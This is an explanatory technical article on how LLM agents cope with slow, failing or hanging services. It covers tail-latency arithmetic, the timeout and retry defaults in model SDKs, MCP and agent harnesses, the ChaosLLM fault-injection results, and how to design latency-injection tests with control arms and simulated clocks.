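# Latency spikes and timeouts as stress tests of LLM agents

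## LLM agents and slow or failing services

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a task, selects an action such as a database lookup or a web search, reads the result and selects the next action, until it produces an answer. The program, called the harness, sends the conversation to the model, carries out the actions and enforces limits.

Nearly every pass around that loop depends on computers that somebody else operates. These computers are sometimes slow, sometimes return errors, and occasionally return nothing. Engineers can test how an agent copes by causing such failures on purpose, under control, which is called fault injection. When the fault is an added delay, the practice is called latency injection. Both practices are older than agents, and operators of large websites know them as part of chaos engineering.

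### One run, wait by wait

For example, when a customer asks to return a pair of shoes for a refund, the harness sends the message to the model with instructions and a list of tools. Unless the shop hosts its own model, this request goes over the internet to a model API, a paid service from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The harness waits for the reply, which contains a tool call, a structured request to look up the order. The harness passes the tool call to the order database and waits again. It adds the result to the conversation, sends the whole conversation back to the model and waits a third time. The model returns a tool call for the refund, so the harness calls the payment system and waits a fourth time. It then sends the result to the model and waits a fifth time while the model writes its answer to the customer.

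Even that very short run has five waits on three outside systems. Some waits contain others. If the shop connects its payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools, the harness waits for an MCP server while that server waits for the payment company, and each wait may have its own time limit.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications and split their running time among the language model, sandboxes (isolated machines where an agent can run code or operate a desktop), search, databases, MCP calls and several smaller parts. In half of the applications, the language model was not the main source of running time. One agent that operates a graphical desktop spent over 70% of its time on the sandbox.

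How an agent's time divides depends a lot on the job. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, measured customer-service agents in September 2026 and found a median wait of about 2.7 seconds for each model reply, compared with an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds of computing in the agent's own software. The wait grew by about 19 milliseconds for each token (a word or part of one) in the model's answer. The length of the conversation so far made no difference within the range observed. Tools take a larger share of the time in other jobs. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts tool execution at 13% to 48% of total time across the harnesses and task sets it profiled.

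In the usual design, which *SPORK* (2026) describes, the loop is serial. The model reasons, emits a tool call, and resumes only once the result is in. Because the model isn't running while the harness waits on a tool, it can't detect a problem or switch to another route. Until the wait ends, only the harness can do either.

### Latency and the ways a service can fail

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving the response. Since it varies from call to call, engineers describe it with percentiles. Half of all calls finish within the median, or 50th percentile, and 99% finish within the 99th. Tail latency is the latency at the high percentiles, which describe the slowest few calls.

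Most tool calls can be fast while a few are very slow. In *SPORK*'s figures for BrowseComp, a benchmark in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took at least 70 seconds. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 4,300 sessions of real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of the total time spent on tools.

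Some long waits are expected. A coding agent, for example, may start a build or a long test suite that is supposed to take ten minutes. A latency spike is a temporary rise in response time well above the usual level for that service, so recognising one requires knowing the usual level.

A timeout is a limit on how long a caller waits for a response. When it expires, the caller knows only that no answer came in time. The action may still have succeeded. For example, a payment company may have issued a refund but been slow to confirm it. A hang is a call that never returns on its own and ends only if a caller's timeout cuts it off.

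*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out standard definitions of faults, errors and failures for research on dependable computing. Roughly, a fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the bad state it produces inside a system, and a failure is what the system's users notice. For an agent, the main distinction is between timing failures, in which the answer is late or missing, and content failures, in which an answer arrives but is wrong or unusable, like an order record for the wrong customer or an empty page of search results.

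Content failures can be hard to spot from the outside. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies hosting openly available models sent errors under a status code meaning success. A harness that checks only the status code would pass such an error to the agent as a normal result. A quick, correctly labelled refusal, such as one sent because the caller has made too many requests, is easier to recognize. It contains nothing the agent can use for its task, but it clearly identifies the problem.

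How long a fault lasts matters as much as its type. A transient fault clears by itself, so a quick retry may well succeed. An intermittent fault comes and goes, so one successful call is little evidence that the next will succeed. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, and retrying before then is useless. An agent cannot tell from a single slow call which of the three it faces.

Large outages seem more likely to be persistent than intermittent. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) examined more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft between 2020 and 2022 and reported 1.81 times more with persistent effects than with intermittent ones. But the count includes only incidents serious enough for staff to log as outages, not two-second delays that resolved themselves, so an agent builder can't use the ratio to predict whether a typical slow call will persist.

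### Why long runs meet slow calls

Suppose each call is slow with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one call is quick is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* calls in a run are quick is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run therefore meets at least one slow call with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 1% chance of being slow (*p* = 1%), about 39% of runs with 50 calls will include at least one slow call, even though most people would call that service reliable.

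Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google made this effect famous with an example that *The Tail at Scale* (2015) summarises. A server normally responds in 10 milliseconds, but its 99th-percentile response time is one second. A user whose request needs one such server waits a second one time in a hundred. If the request needs answers from 100 servers at once, 63% of users wait longer than a second. *Tail Scale*, a blog post on the same problem, gives the general formula for a client that waits on many calls together.

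Agents mostly make their calls one after another, so the delays from slow calls add up. In Dean and Barroso's case, the servers work in parallel and the user waits for the slowest, so two slow servers are hardly worse than one. Making the calls in sequence does not change the chance of meeting a slow one.

How many calls does a run make? In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median user request led to only 2 tool calls, but the 90th percentile was 30 and the 99th was 113. Here is the formula for those lengths, with the 50-call run for comparison:

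| Calls in the run | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 113 | 11% | 68% | 99.7% |

Counting only tool calls understates an agent's exposure to slow calls, because model calls can be slow too. But many agents make few calls. In monitoring data from Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single service call, and only 18% involved three or more. Slow calls are routine for long-running agents but fairly rare for short-running ones.

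The formula's weak point is its assumption that calls are slow independently of one another. Slowdowns cluster in time, because an overloaded service is slow for everyone who calls it during the same period. Clustering concentrates slow calls in fewer runs without changing the average number per run. With 50 calls, each with a 1% chance of being slow, that average is half a slow call. If the calls are independent, 39% of runs are affected, most with only one or two slow calls. If calls are slow or quick together in blocks of ten, only about 5% of runs are affected, but those runs have around ten slow calls each. If a run's calls are all slow or all quick, 1% of runs are affected, and every call in them is slow.

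Averages are therefore a poor guide to the worst case. A test that delays a random 1% of calls reproduces scattered slow calls, but it will almost never reproduce a sustained slowdown, in which a call, its retry and the call after that are all slow.

Switching to another company's service may not avoid an outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Services that look separate can also depend on the same infrastructure. In October 2025, according to the network company Akamai, a timing bug in Amazon's cloud deleted the address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in one region. Systems that relied on DynamoDB there, including many of Amazon's own internal systems, could no longer look up its address. An agent might have lost all its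 tools at once if they all relied on DynamoDB in that region.

### How often services are slow or down

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring a realistic *p* for model APIs. In the last quarter of 2025, the share of slow responses ranged from under 0.3% to nearly 5%, depending on the provider and the model. Still assuming independence, a run of 50 calls would have about a 14% chance of at least one slow response at the low end of that range and about a 92% chance at the high end. They did not publish the threshold for counting a response as slow, so the range shows how much services differ but not how long anyone waited.

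In Sreenivasa's measurements, 90% of 3,549 steps waited between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds for the model. That is reassuring, but the measurements cover only Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one cloud platform. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) found much more variation in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, an older and broader study. They sent the same questions to several model APIs once an hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds to reply, while the response times of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro barely varied. Newer models have since replaced these, and the exact numbers are probably out of date, but it still seems wise to measure the particular service an agent will use before choosing any time limit.

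Errors are easier to count than delays. Datadog, which monitors software for other companies, found that 5% of its customers' model calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send to a provider, caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March. Datadog warns that its customers rely more on cloud services than companies in general do. Its published breakdown has no separate category for timeouts, and a call that succeeded after four minutes would not count as an error.

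Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed US user reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) describes. It counted a "major disruption day" whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times its normal daily volume. Leading AI platforms had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

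The eightfold rise is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real fall in reliability, but how much is unknown. The total adds up the days for each service, so one bad day across two platforms counts twice. More people depended on these products in 2026 and had reason to complain. A user who sees a frozen chat window can't tell whether the model, the login system or a network in between has failed. The count also leaves out how long each disruption lasted and whether the API that agents use went down along with the chat app.

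Providers' own status pages measure the API more directly. Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls this substandard for business systems. The downtime is almost exactly the 1% in the worked example, but an outage makes calls fail in long blocks rather than one at a time. Such figures are also averages over very different customers. OpenAI's status page carries *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026), a notice of an incident on 4 December. On the same page, OpenAI warns that its availability figures combine all models, subscription tiers and error types, and that an individual customer's experience may differ.

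### A late answer, a timeout error and a hang

Return to the shoes, and suppose the payment system, which normally confirms a refund within a second, has become very slow.

If the confirmation arrives after 40 seconds and the harness is still waiting, the customer has lost some time, but the late answer is as good as a fast one. The refund went through, and the model can report that.

If the harness stops waiting after 30 seconds, it typically adds a timeout error to the conversation. The model then runs again and has to choose what to do without knowing whether the customer has the money. The danger is that it treats the error as proof that nothing happened.

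If the confirmation never comes and nobody has set a timeout, the call hangs. The model receives no message, so it has nothing to interpret or decide. The run stops at the fourth wait, leaving the customer with an unfinished conversation.

Whether the agent receives a late answer or a timeout error depends on both the payment system's delay and the time limits between that system and the model. With a 40-second delay, the agent gets a late answer if the limit is 60 seconds and a timeout error if it is 30. Testers who add such a delay need to know the shortest of these limits to interpret what the agent did.

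## From a slow service to what the model sees

Several programs sit between a slow service and the model, and most of them have a time limit. In order, the limits are in the service itself, the client library that calls it, the MCP client, and the harness, which may limit each tool call and the whole run. The user may also give up before any of these limits is reached.

The model isn't running during the wait, so it can learn of a delay only from text, if at all. A result that took 40 seconds looks the same as one that took two unless the harness adds timestamps.

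### The limits, from the inside out

Many services stop a job that runs too long and return an error. This kind of timeout is relatively informative, because the error comes from the system that was doing the work. PyMongo is the library that connects Python programs to the MongoDB database. Its manual page *Client Side Operation Timeout* lists one error for a server that did not respond in time and another for a server that cancelled the operation. A harness that reports both as "the database timed out" hides the difference from the model.

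The client library is the code that sends the request and waits for the reply. Companies often supply one for their own service as part of a software development kit (SDK). When its time limit, or timeout, expires, the library stops waiting and raises an error in the program that made the call, but the service may keep working on the request. In *Is it still supported to set a request timeout for request?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user explains that OpenAI's SDK does not send its timeout to the API.

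Default time limits differ by a factor of more than 100. HTTPX, a Python library for web requests, allows 5 seconds, according to atproto's *Timeouts*, while the main model SDKs allow 10 minutes. Some libraries have more than one limit. The database client that DataStax documents, for example, has one for each request and another for an operation that needs many requests.

Client libraries often retry too, without informing the agent. Anthropic's *Python SDK*, as of September 2026, waits ten minutes for a reply and by default retries twice after a timeout. OpenAI's *chore(internal): change default timeout to an int* (2025), a code change to its Python SDK, shows the same timeout and number of retries, with a separate 5-second limit for making the connection. Documentation on Mintlify, a host for technical manuals, still listed two retries in April 2026, with growing and partly random pauses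 between attempts. Tools may also retry without informing the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents an SDK in which every client automatically retries connections and reads that time out.

If an API accepts a request but never answers, the model SDKs' default settings keep the harness waiting for half an hour, plus the pauses between retries, before any error appears. If OpenAI's SDK can't connect at all, it gives up after about 15 seconds plus the pauses. When the model API itself fails, the error can't reach the model, so only code in the harness can respond.

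A model that is working normally can still exceed these limits if its answer is long. Anthropic's SDK then closes the connection and resends the request without having received anything, so slow progress looks like an outage. For requests that take more than ten minutes, Anthropic's *HTTP errors* recommends streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece, or batches, in which the harness submits requests and collects the results later. Both also avoid long idle connections, which some networks drop.

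SoftwareMill's *Timeouts and retries* documents a library for calling model APIs, and the library's default timeout is also ten minutes. With its default Java components, the timer stops when the response headers arrive, before the answer does, so a streamed answer that starts promptly and then stalls could presumably exceed the limit.

Some companies put a gateway between the harness and the model API, which adds another timeout. Cloudflare's *Request timeouts and retries with AI Gateway* announced a feature in February 2025 that lets customers set a time limit after which the gateway retries the request or uses a fallback. If the retry or fallback succeeds, the harness receives an ordinary answer and may have no record that the first attempt failed.

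For tools connected through MCP, the MCP client applies the next time limit. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July, recommends a timeout on every request. When the timeout expires, the client should cancel the request, stop waiting and ignore any response that arrives afterwards, so a correct answer that comes one second late never reaches the model.

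The protocol doesn't specify the length of the timeout or the wording of the error. In version 1 of MCP's Python SDK, the message was "Timed out while waiting for response to ClientRequest. Waited 5.0 seconds." Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* gives the version 2 text as "Request 'tools/call' timed out", which omits the number of seconds. The error code also changed, from 408 to −32001. A harness that still checks for 408 will keep running after the upgrade but will treat timeouts as some other kind of error.

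Version 2 also sends the server a cancellation when the client's time limit expires. Version 1 sent nothing, so the server kept working on a request nobody was waiting for. The cancellation may still arrive after the work has finished, and a server may ignore it if the request can't be cancelled.

Whether the model receives the SDK's exact wording depends on the harness. *Increase timeout for remote MCP servers?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the record of a flight search that OpenAI's hosted MCP client abandoned after 60 seconds. The record contains the error type, the code 408 and the version 1 message. The client timed out even though the developer had been sending regular keep-alive signals.

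Harnesses also set a time limit for each tool, sometimes by passing a timeout to the MCP client and sometimes with their own timer. MCP tool calls in the coding tool Cursor time out at 60 seconds, as the company confirmed in *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*. LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, allows 5 seconds. In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a LiveKit user raised the limit on web connections to 30 seconds and still got timeouts, because the 5-second limit on MCP responses was a separate setting.

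When a time limit on the whole run expires, the harness stops the loop, and the model gets no error and no further turn. Such limits are common in benchmarks, where a stuck run would otherwise hold up the experiment. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) kept each task's limit the same across three harnesses, so that differences in the results would come from the harnesses' planning and retries.

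No default setting determines how long a user will wait before pressing a stop button or closing the window. If this closes the stream an MCP server was going to use to respond over the web, the server must treat it as a cancellation. When the server runs as a program on the same machine, the client has to send an explicit cancellation message instead. The interruption appears in the model's context only if the user comes back and the harness records what happened.

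### Progress messages and background jobs

A blocked call is fine for a quick database query, but Agentic AI Foundation points out that it suits long jobs badly, such as converting a video or preparing a report. A single timeout can't serve both well, because one long enough for the report will leave the harness waiting far too long when a quick query hangs.

One remedy is for the server to send progress notifications, which report how far the work has got. The MCP specification lets a client restart its timeout timer whenever one arrives, but this is off by default in version 1 of the TypeScript SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *Type Alias RequestOptions*. Cursor had not turned it on when a developer reported the problem, so its tool calls timed out after 60 seconds even when the server reported progress.

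If a client restarts a 30-second timeout at every progress message, a server that sends one every 20 seconds can keep it waiting forever. The specification therefore recommends a maximum wait that applies regardless of progress, but the TypeScript SDK sets none unless the developer chooses one. Progress messages also don't guarantee that work is advancing, because a badly written server could send them on a timer while the database behind it hangs.

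The other remedy is to turn the call into a background job. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a standard way to do this, a developer could split one slow tool into three, as an earlier MCP proposal describes. One tool started the job and returned a tracking number, another reported its status, and a third fetched the result. The model had to keep checking whether the job was done, which is called polling. Checking a ten-minute job every 30 seconds would take about 20 extra model calls.

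MCP's Tasks feature moves the polling into the harness. It first appeared in the specification of November 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that it had moved from the experimental core to an official extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets out the steps:

1. The client declares with its request that it can handle tasks.
2. The server decides whether the job needs one. If so, it replies at once with a task ID, a status, a suggested polling interval and a time after which it may discard the task.
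3. The client asks for the status at that interval until the server reports that the task has completed, failed or been cancelled.
4. If the task has completed, the same reply contains the result, which the harness can then give to the model.

The server can reply to the harness with the status "working" while the job is still running, which a blocked call does not allow. The server must also store the task before it returns the ID, so a harness that saves the ID can resume polling after a crash.

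Tasks still need time limits, since a status request can hang like any other, and a job can stay "working" indefinitely. By default, Strands Agents, an open-source harness, allows 60 seconds for each request about a task and 5 minutes for the whole operation. The wait ends when either limit expires, and progress resets only the shorter one, so a healthy ten-minute job would fail. The harness can ask the server to cancel, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the job anyway.

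### One 40-second delay, three outcomes

The defaults differ enough that the same delay can be harmless in one agent and fatal in another:

| Software | Default limit | Retries or extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Python SDK (September 2026) | 10 minutes per request | Two retries |
| OpenAI's Python SDK (February 2025) | 10 minutes per request, 5 seconds to connect | Two retries |
| MCP's TypeScript SDK, version 1 | 60 seconds per request | Progress can restart the clock if the harness allows it |
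| Cursor | 60 seconds per MCP tool call | Progress does not restart the clock |
| LiveKit | 5 seconds per MCP response | None stated |
| Strands Agents | 60 seconds per task request, 5 minutes overall | Progress restarts the 60-second clock |

The figures for the three harnesses come from undated pages, so a builder should check them against the installed version.

Suppose a tool that normally takes 2 seconds starts taking 40 seconds on every attempt. If the client's timeout is 60 seconds, the harness waits 40 seconds and the model receives an ordinary result.

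Now suppose the client has a 30-second limit and makes two silent retries. The client abandons the first attempt at 30 seconds and starts again. Mintlify's documentation of OpenAI's Ruby SDK confirms that each retry there gets a fresh window of the full length. With a limit of *T* seconds, *r* retries and pauses that add up to *B* seconds, the error appears after

(*r* + 1) × *T* + *B*.

Here the three attempts take 30 seconds each, plus the pauses between them, so the model receives a single error after at least 90 seconds. Each attempt would have succeeded if the client had waited ten seconds longer. The user has waited more than twice as long for the error as the answer would have taken, and if the model calls the tool again, the client starts three more attempts.

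The last case keeps the 30-second limit and the retries, and adds a 60-second limit on the whole run. The harness kills the run during the second attempt, or earlier if the run had already used some of its time, so the model receives nothing from the call.

| Settings | What the model receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| 60-second client limit | An ordinary result | After 40 seconds |
| 30-second client limit, two retries | One timeout error | After at least 90 seconds |
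| The same, with a 60-second limit on the run | Nothing | The run ends by 60 seconds |

Retries also have to fit inside the limits around them. Suppose the client with the 30-second limit runs inside an MCP server, and the harness's MCP client waits 60 seconds. The MCP client times out before the inner client finishes retrying, so the model gets a generic MCP timeout message. A more useful error from the inner client, perhaps naming the database that failed to respond, comes too late. For that error to reach the model, every outer limit must be longer than (*r* + 1) × *T* + *B*.

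### ChaosLLM's test of slow and hanging tools

Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on software reliability, tested both slow responses and hangs. ChaosLLM wraps each tool in a thin layer of code that can interfere with the call without changing the agent or the tool. The layer simulates a slow response by pausing before it returns the correct result, and a hang by never returning.

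Iannillo gave an agent built with LangChain five small tasks: converting euros to dollars, splitting a restaurant bill, calculating a body mass index, estimating a driving time, and calculating how many years ago gravity was discovered. The agent had simple tools such as a calculator, a search tool and a clock. Three OpenAI models, which the paper calls gpt-4, gpt-4-mini and o3, attempted each task three times under each of five faults, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per fault. Each run was allowed 60 seconds.

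| Fault | Correct | Wrong without warning | Over 60 seconds | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hang | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Obviously garbled result | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

All 45 slow runs were correct, while hangs caused 28 of the 29 timeouts. (The paper's text counts hang timeouts as 12 of 23 incorrect outcomes, which doesn't match its table.) These agents gave the most wrong answers when a tool returned slightly wrong results, so a tool that was on time but faulty misled them more than a late one.

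Iannillo's execution traces show that in all 15 correct runs under a hang, the agent did the sum itself and never called the blocked tool, so none of these runs was a recovery. The o3 model got 9 of its 15 hang runs right and the other two models got 3 each. This gap reflects how often each model could manage without a calculator. On the gravity question, every model needed the clock to learn the current date, and all three timed out.

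The models' habit of skipping tools also weakens the result for slow tools. If they skipped tools about as often in the slow runs, roughly a third of those 45 runs were never delayed. The paper doesn't give the length of the delay, but it must have been short enough for the runs to finish within 60 seconds. Iannillo's own summary from February 2026 adds the condition "under generous timeouts".

The experiment did not test a call that timed out and returned a timeout error to the model. The closest condition was the unreachable tool, which refused the call immediately. The agents often found another way to the answer, but gpt-4-mini passed the raw error text to the user in five runs. Without the clock, the two weaker models assumed the year was 2023.

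All 45 runs succeeded, but 45 is also a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 6% would produce no failures about one time in sixteen. They were not independent, since they repeated the same five questions.

A late answer that arrives within every limit is probably harmless to other agents that simply wait, too, because the model receives the same text either way. The finding that slow tools don't cause failures does not extend to long tasks. With a 10-second delay on every call, an agent that makes one call finishes well within a minute, but one that makes six calls in sequence uses up the whole minute on delays. ChaosLLM's faults also lasted for the entire run, so no retry could succeed. Its tools only looked things up or calculated, so repeating a call could not, for example, issue a refund twice.

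Later studies use more realistic workloads. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* has 25 multi-step tasks on real MCP servers. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) covers 275 runs of five agent systems. Its ten faults include slow tools and slow communication between agents, though its purpose is to help engineers locate a fault from the records of a run.

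## How a latency injection test is built

To produce a late answer, a timeout error or a hang on purpose, a tester has to plan the delay around the agent's time limits before the first run.

### From circuit boards to agents

Fault injection dates from the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards to see how a computer would behave. Engineers later used software to imitate faults in processors and memory, and then in the messages between services, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recounts. They cause these failures on purpose because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

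Netflix (2011) introduced Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during the working day, and Latency Monkey, which added delays to the communication between services. Netflix's Ariel Tseitlin explained Latency Monkey in ACM Queue in 2013. A failed server is fairly easy to replace, but one that still works but responds slowly is harder to detect and harder to survive. With a very long delay, Latency Monkey could also imitate an outage without taking the service down. Slides in the archive of the network operators' group NANOG show that engineers could apply it to every request, a percentage of requests or particular addresses.

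In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) turned this practice into an experimental method. Engineers pick a measure of normal behaviour, which at Netflix was the number of video streams starting each second. They predict that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group, cause a failure in the experimental group only, and look for a difference. O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering* distinguishes the method from fault injection, which tests one condition. Chaos engineering often uses fault injection, but it aims to learn something new about the system.

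In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, a plan for a doctoral project, Owotogbe (2025) proposed using chaos engineering to test groups of LLM agents. Benchmarks such as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) have since put the idea into practice.

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next even when no fault is injected. In this respect, agents are harder to test than video streaming, where Netflix's measure followed a predictable daily curve. Much of the procedure below is meant to separate the effect of a delay from ordinary variation between runs.

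### Step 1: choose the boundary

A tester can add the delay to calls to the model API, to tool calls, to messages between agents, or to the network underneath. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that covers the first three. Developers mark these points in their existing code once, and a configuration file specifies which of them to disturb. For example, a rule can apply only to the planning agent's model calls. The tool also records each step of the run with its timing and labels the steps it has slowed.

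A proxy is a program that passes messages between two others. AgentBreak, an open-source tool whose version 0.4.6 came out in April 2026, is a proxy for model API and MCP traffic. To use it, the developer only has to give the agent the proxy's address instead of the real service's. Network-level tools don't require this change, but they may also slow unrelated traffic on the same connection.

The delay has to be added outside the program whose time limit the tester wants to trigger. Suppose the shop's refund tool uses a client library to call the payment company. If the tester wraps the whole tool and pauses there, as ChaosLLM does, the pause happens before the library starts its call or after it finishes, so it can't trigger the library's timeout or retries. A proxy that adds the delay between the library and the payment company can trigger both.

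### Step 2: choose delays around each timeout

Netflix later automated its experiments with a platform called ChAP. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments that the company generated for each dependency: an outright failure, a delay just below the highest configured timeout, and a delay 5% above it. For the second experiment, Netflix subtracted the dependency's 99th-percentile latency from the timeout, because an injected delay adds to the time the call already takes.

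Suppose an order lookup normally takes 2 seconds, and 4 at the 99th percentile. The client library has a 30-second timeout and doesn't retry, and the MCP client outside it waits 60 seconds.

| Added delay | Normal total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | A late answer |
| 25 seconds | 27 seconds | A late answer on almost every call |
| 28 seconds | 30 seconds | A late answer on about half the calls and a timeout on the rest |
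| 32 seconds | Cut off at 30 seconds | A timeout error |

The 28-second delay is realistic, but it mixes two conditions, so the tester has to sort those runs by what happened to each call. A ten-minute delay in the same place would add nothing, because the client library would still time out after 30 seconds, before the MCP client reached its limit. Testing that limit requires a delay of more than 60 seconds between the MCP client and the MCP server.

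Tests of streamed answers also need delays between the pieces. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) used a scripted stand-in for a model provider. In some tests, the stand-in sent nothing for 5 seconds once, or for 70 seconds on every attempt. In others, it sent a piece of the answer every 1.5 or 8.5 seconds. With a 2-second timeout, a stream with 1.5-second gaps can finish if the timer restarts at each piece, but fails if the timer covers the whole answer.

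Short delays often test less than they appear to. AgentBreak's sample configuration adds 2 to 5 seconds to model calls, which would almost never trigger the default timeouts in the main model SDKs, even if the tester repeated the test many times.

### Step 3: choose a schedule

A single delay affects one attempt, so one retry gets past it. A burst affects several attempts in a row, so a client that retries twice fails on a burst of three. Intermittent delays can mislead an agent that takes one success as proof of recovery. Under permanent delays, the agent can only wait, find another route or stop.

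Independent random delays rarely produce several slow calls in a row. AgentBreak's sample configuration slows each call with 30% probability, so a call and its two retries are all slow only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time.

A burst can end after a set number of calls or a set length of time. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* introduced a proxy, MCP-Injector, that counts calls. With this method, an agent that waits a minute before retrying gains nothing over one that retries at once, so the test can't measure the benefit of backoff. A 60-second burst can reveal that benefit, but it is harder to reproduce because the agent won't reach the same step at the same moment in every run.

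The tester also has to decide when in the task the delay or failure starts. Delaying only the first call of every run would miss problems that arise when an agent is interrupted partway through. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests switching between model providers mid-conversation, assigns a failure to a particular turn in each of 150 conversations, late enough that the replacement model has a history to continue from.

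### Step 4: run the control arms

An arm is a set of runs under one condition. A full latency test has five.

| Arm | What the tester does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No proxy | Runs the agent normally | Normal success and normal variation |
| Null proxy | Passes every call through a proxy unchanged | Any effect of the test equipment |
| Pure delay | Delivers the correct result late but within every limit | The effect of lost time |
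| Immediate timeout error | Returns the error text at once | The effect of the error text |
| Hang | Never returns an answer | The combined effect of waiting, time limits, retries and any error |

MCP-Injector found no significant difference between its no-proxy and null-proxy arms in 18 comparisons. This is some evidence that the faults, not the proxy, caused the later damage.

The tester should run the no-proxy arm twice to see how far two sets of normal runs differ. Seyedghorban and colleagues' own trial shows why. They gave two systems 30 programming tasks, five times each, with and without a single one-second delay. They divided the extra running time by the injected delay and called the result amplification. In a simple two-agent system, the mean amplification was 1.05 for a delayed model call and 1.30 for a delayed message between the agents. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents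 design, write and test software together, the means were 48 and 59.

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as one delay cascading through many later steps, but ordinary variation is at least as plausible an explanation. Unless a timer expired, the delay gave the agents nothing new to react to, and ChatDev's runs can vary in length for unrelated reasons. The medians were only 14 and 7, which suggests that a few very long runs pulled up the means. Since the injected delay was one second, a chance difference of 48 seconds counts as an amplification of 48. Comparing two sets of undelayed runs in the same way would show how much of the effect remains without the delay.

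### Why an immediate timeout error is a different test

llmmas-otel offers a delay and a timeout error as separate faults, and so does the test module in *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models. The immediate error is quick and cheap. It can give the model the same words as a real timeout, so it's a good way to study how the model responds to those words.

Injecting an immediate timeout error leaves out most of what happens before the model reads the error. A real timeout uses up the whole time limit, and does so again on each retry, while the immediate error uses no time. If the injected error replaces the call, the client library's timer and retries also never run.

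More seriously, the service never receives the request. In the refund example, an immediate error means the customer has certainly not been paid, so retrying does no harm. After a real timeout, retrying could pay the customer twice.

Waiting also ties up resources. In one Netflix experiment, Basiri and colleagues added about 900 milliseconds to calls that ran through Hystrix, a library that by default gives each kind of call a pool of ten threads, each handling one job at a time. Soon every thread in the pool was waiting, and Hystrix rejected new calls and served substitute content. The timeout was far above the service's 99th-percentile latency, so the engineers lowered it. Injecting immediate errors would have hidden the problem, because each thread would have been freed right away. A harness that runs many agents at once could have a similar weakness.

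For tools that change something, such as one that issues refunds, the tester should delay the request in some runs and the reply in others. If the proxy holds back the request until the caller times out, the payment company may never issue the refund. If the proxy forwards the request and holds back the reply instead, the refund goes through, but the caller times out before receiving confirmation. The model may receive the same error in both cases.

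### Real delays and simulated clocks

Tests that use real delays are slow. With the main model SDKs' default settings, 200 sequential runs in which the model API hangs would take more than four days.

A simulated clock lets testers skip the wait for a real timeout. The harness reads the time from a clock that the test controls, so the test can move it forward ten minutes in an instant. The timeout then expires at the same point in every run. The tester can also make an answer arrive one millisecond too late, which is almost impossible to do reliably in real time.

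A simulated clock affects only the code that reads it. A remote database or model API still runs in real time, and a simulated ten-minute delay doesn't make the network drop an idle connection or keep a thread busy. If a tool returns a real timestamp, it will contradict the simulated time. Simulated clocks therefore suit tests of the harness's own timeout and retry rules, but at least some runs of the whole agent need real delays.

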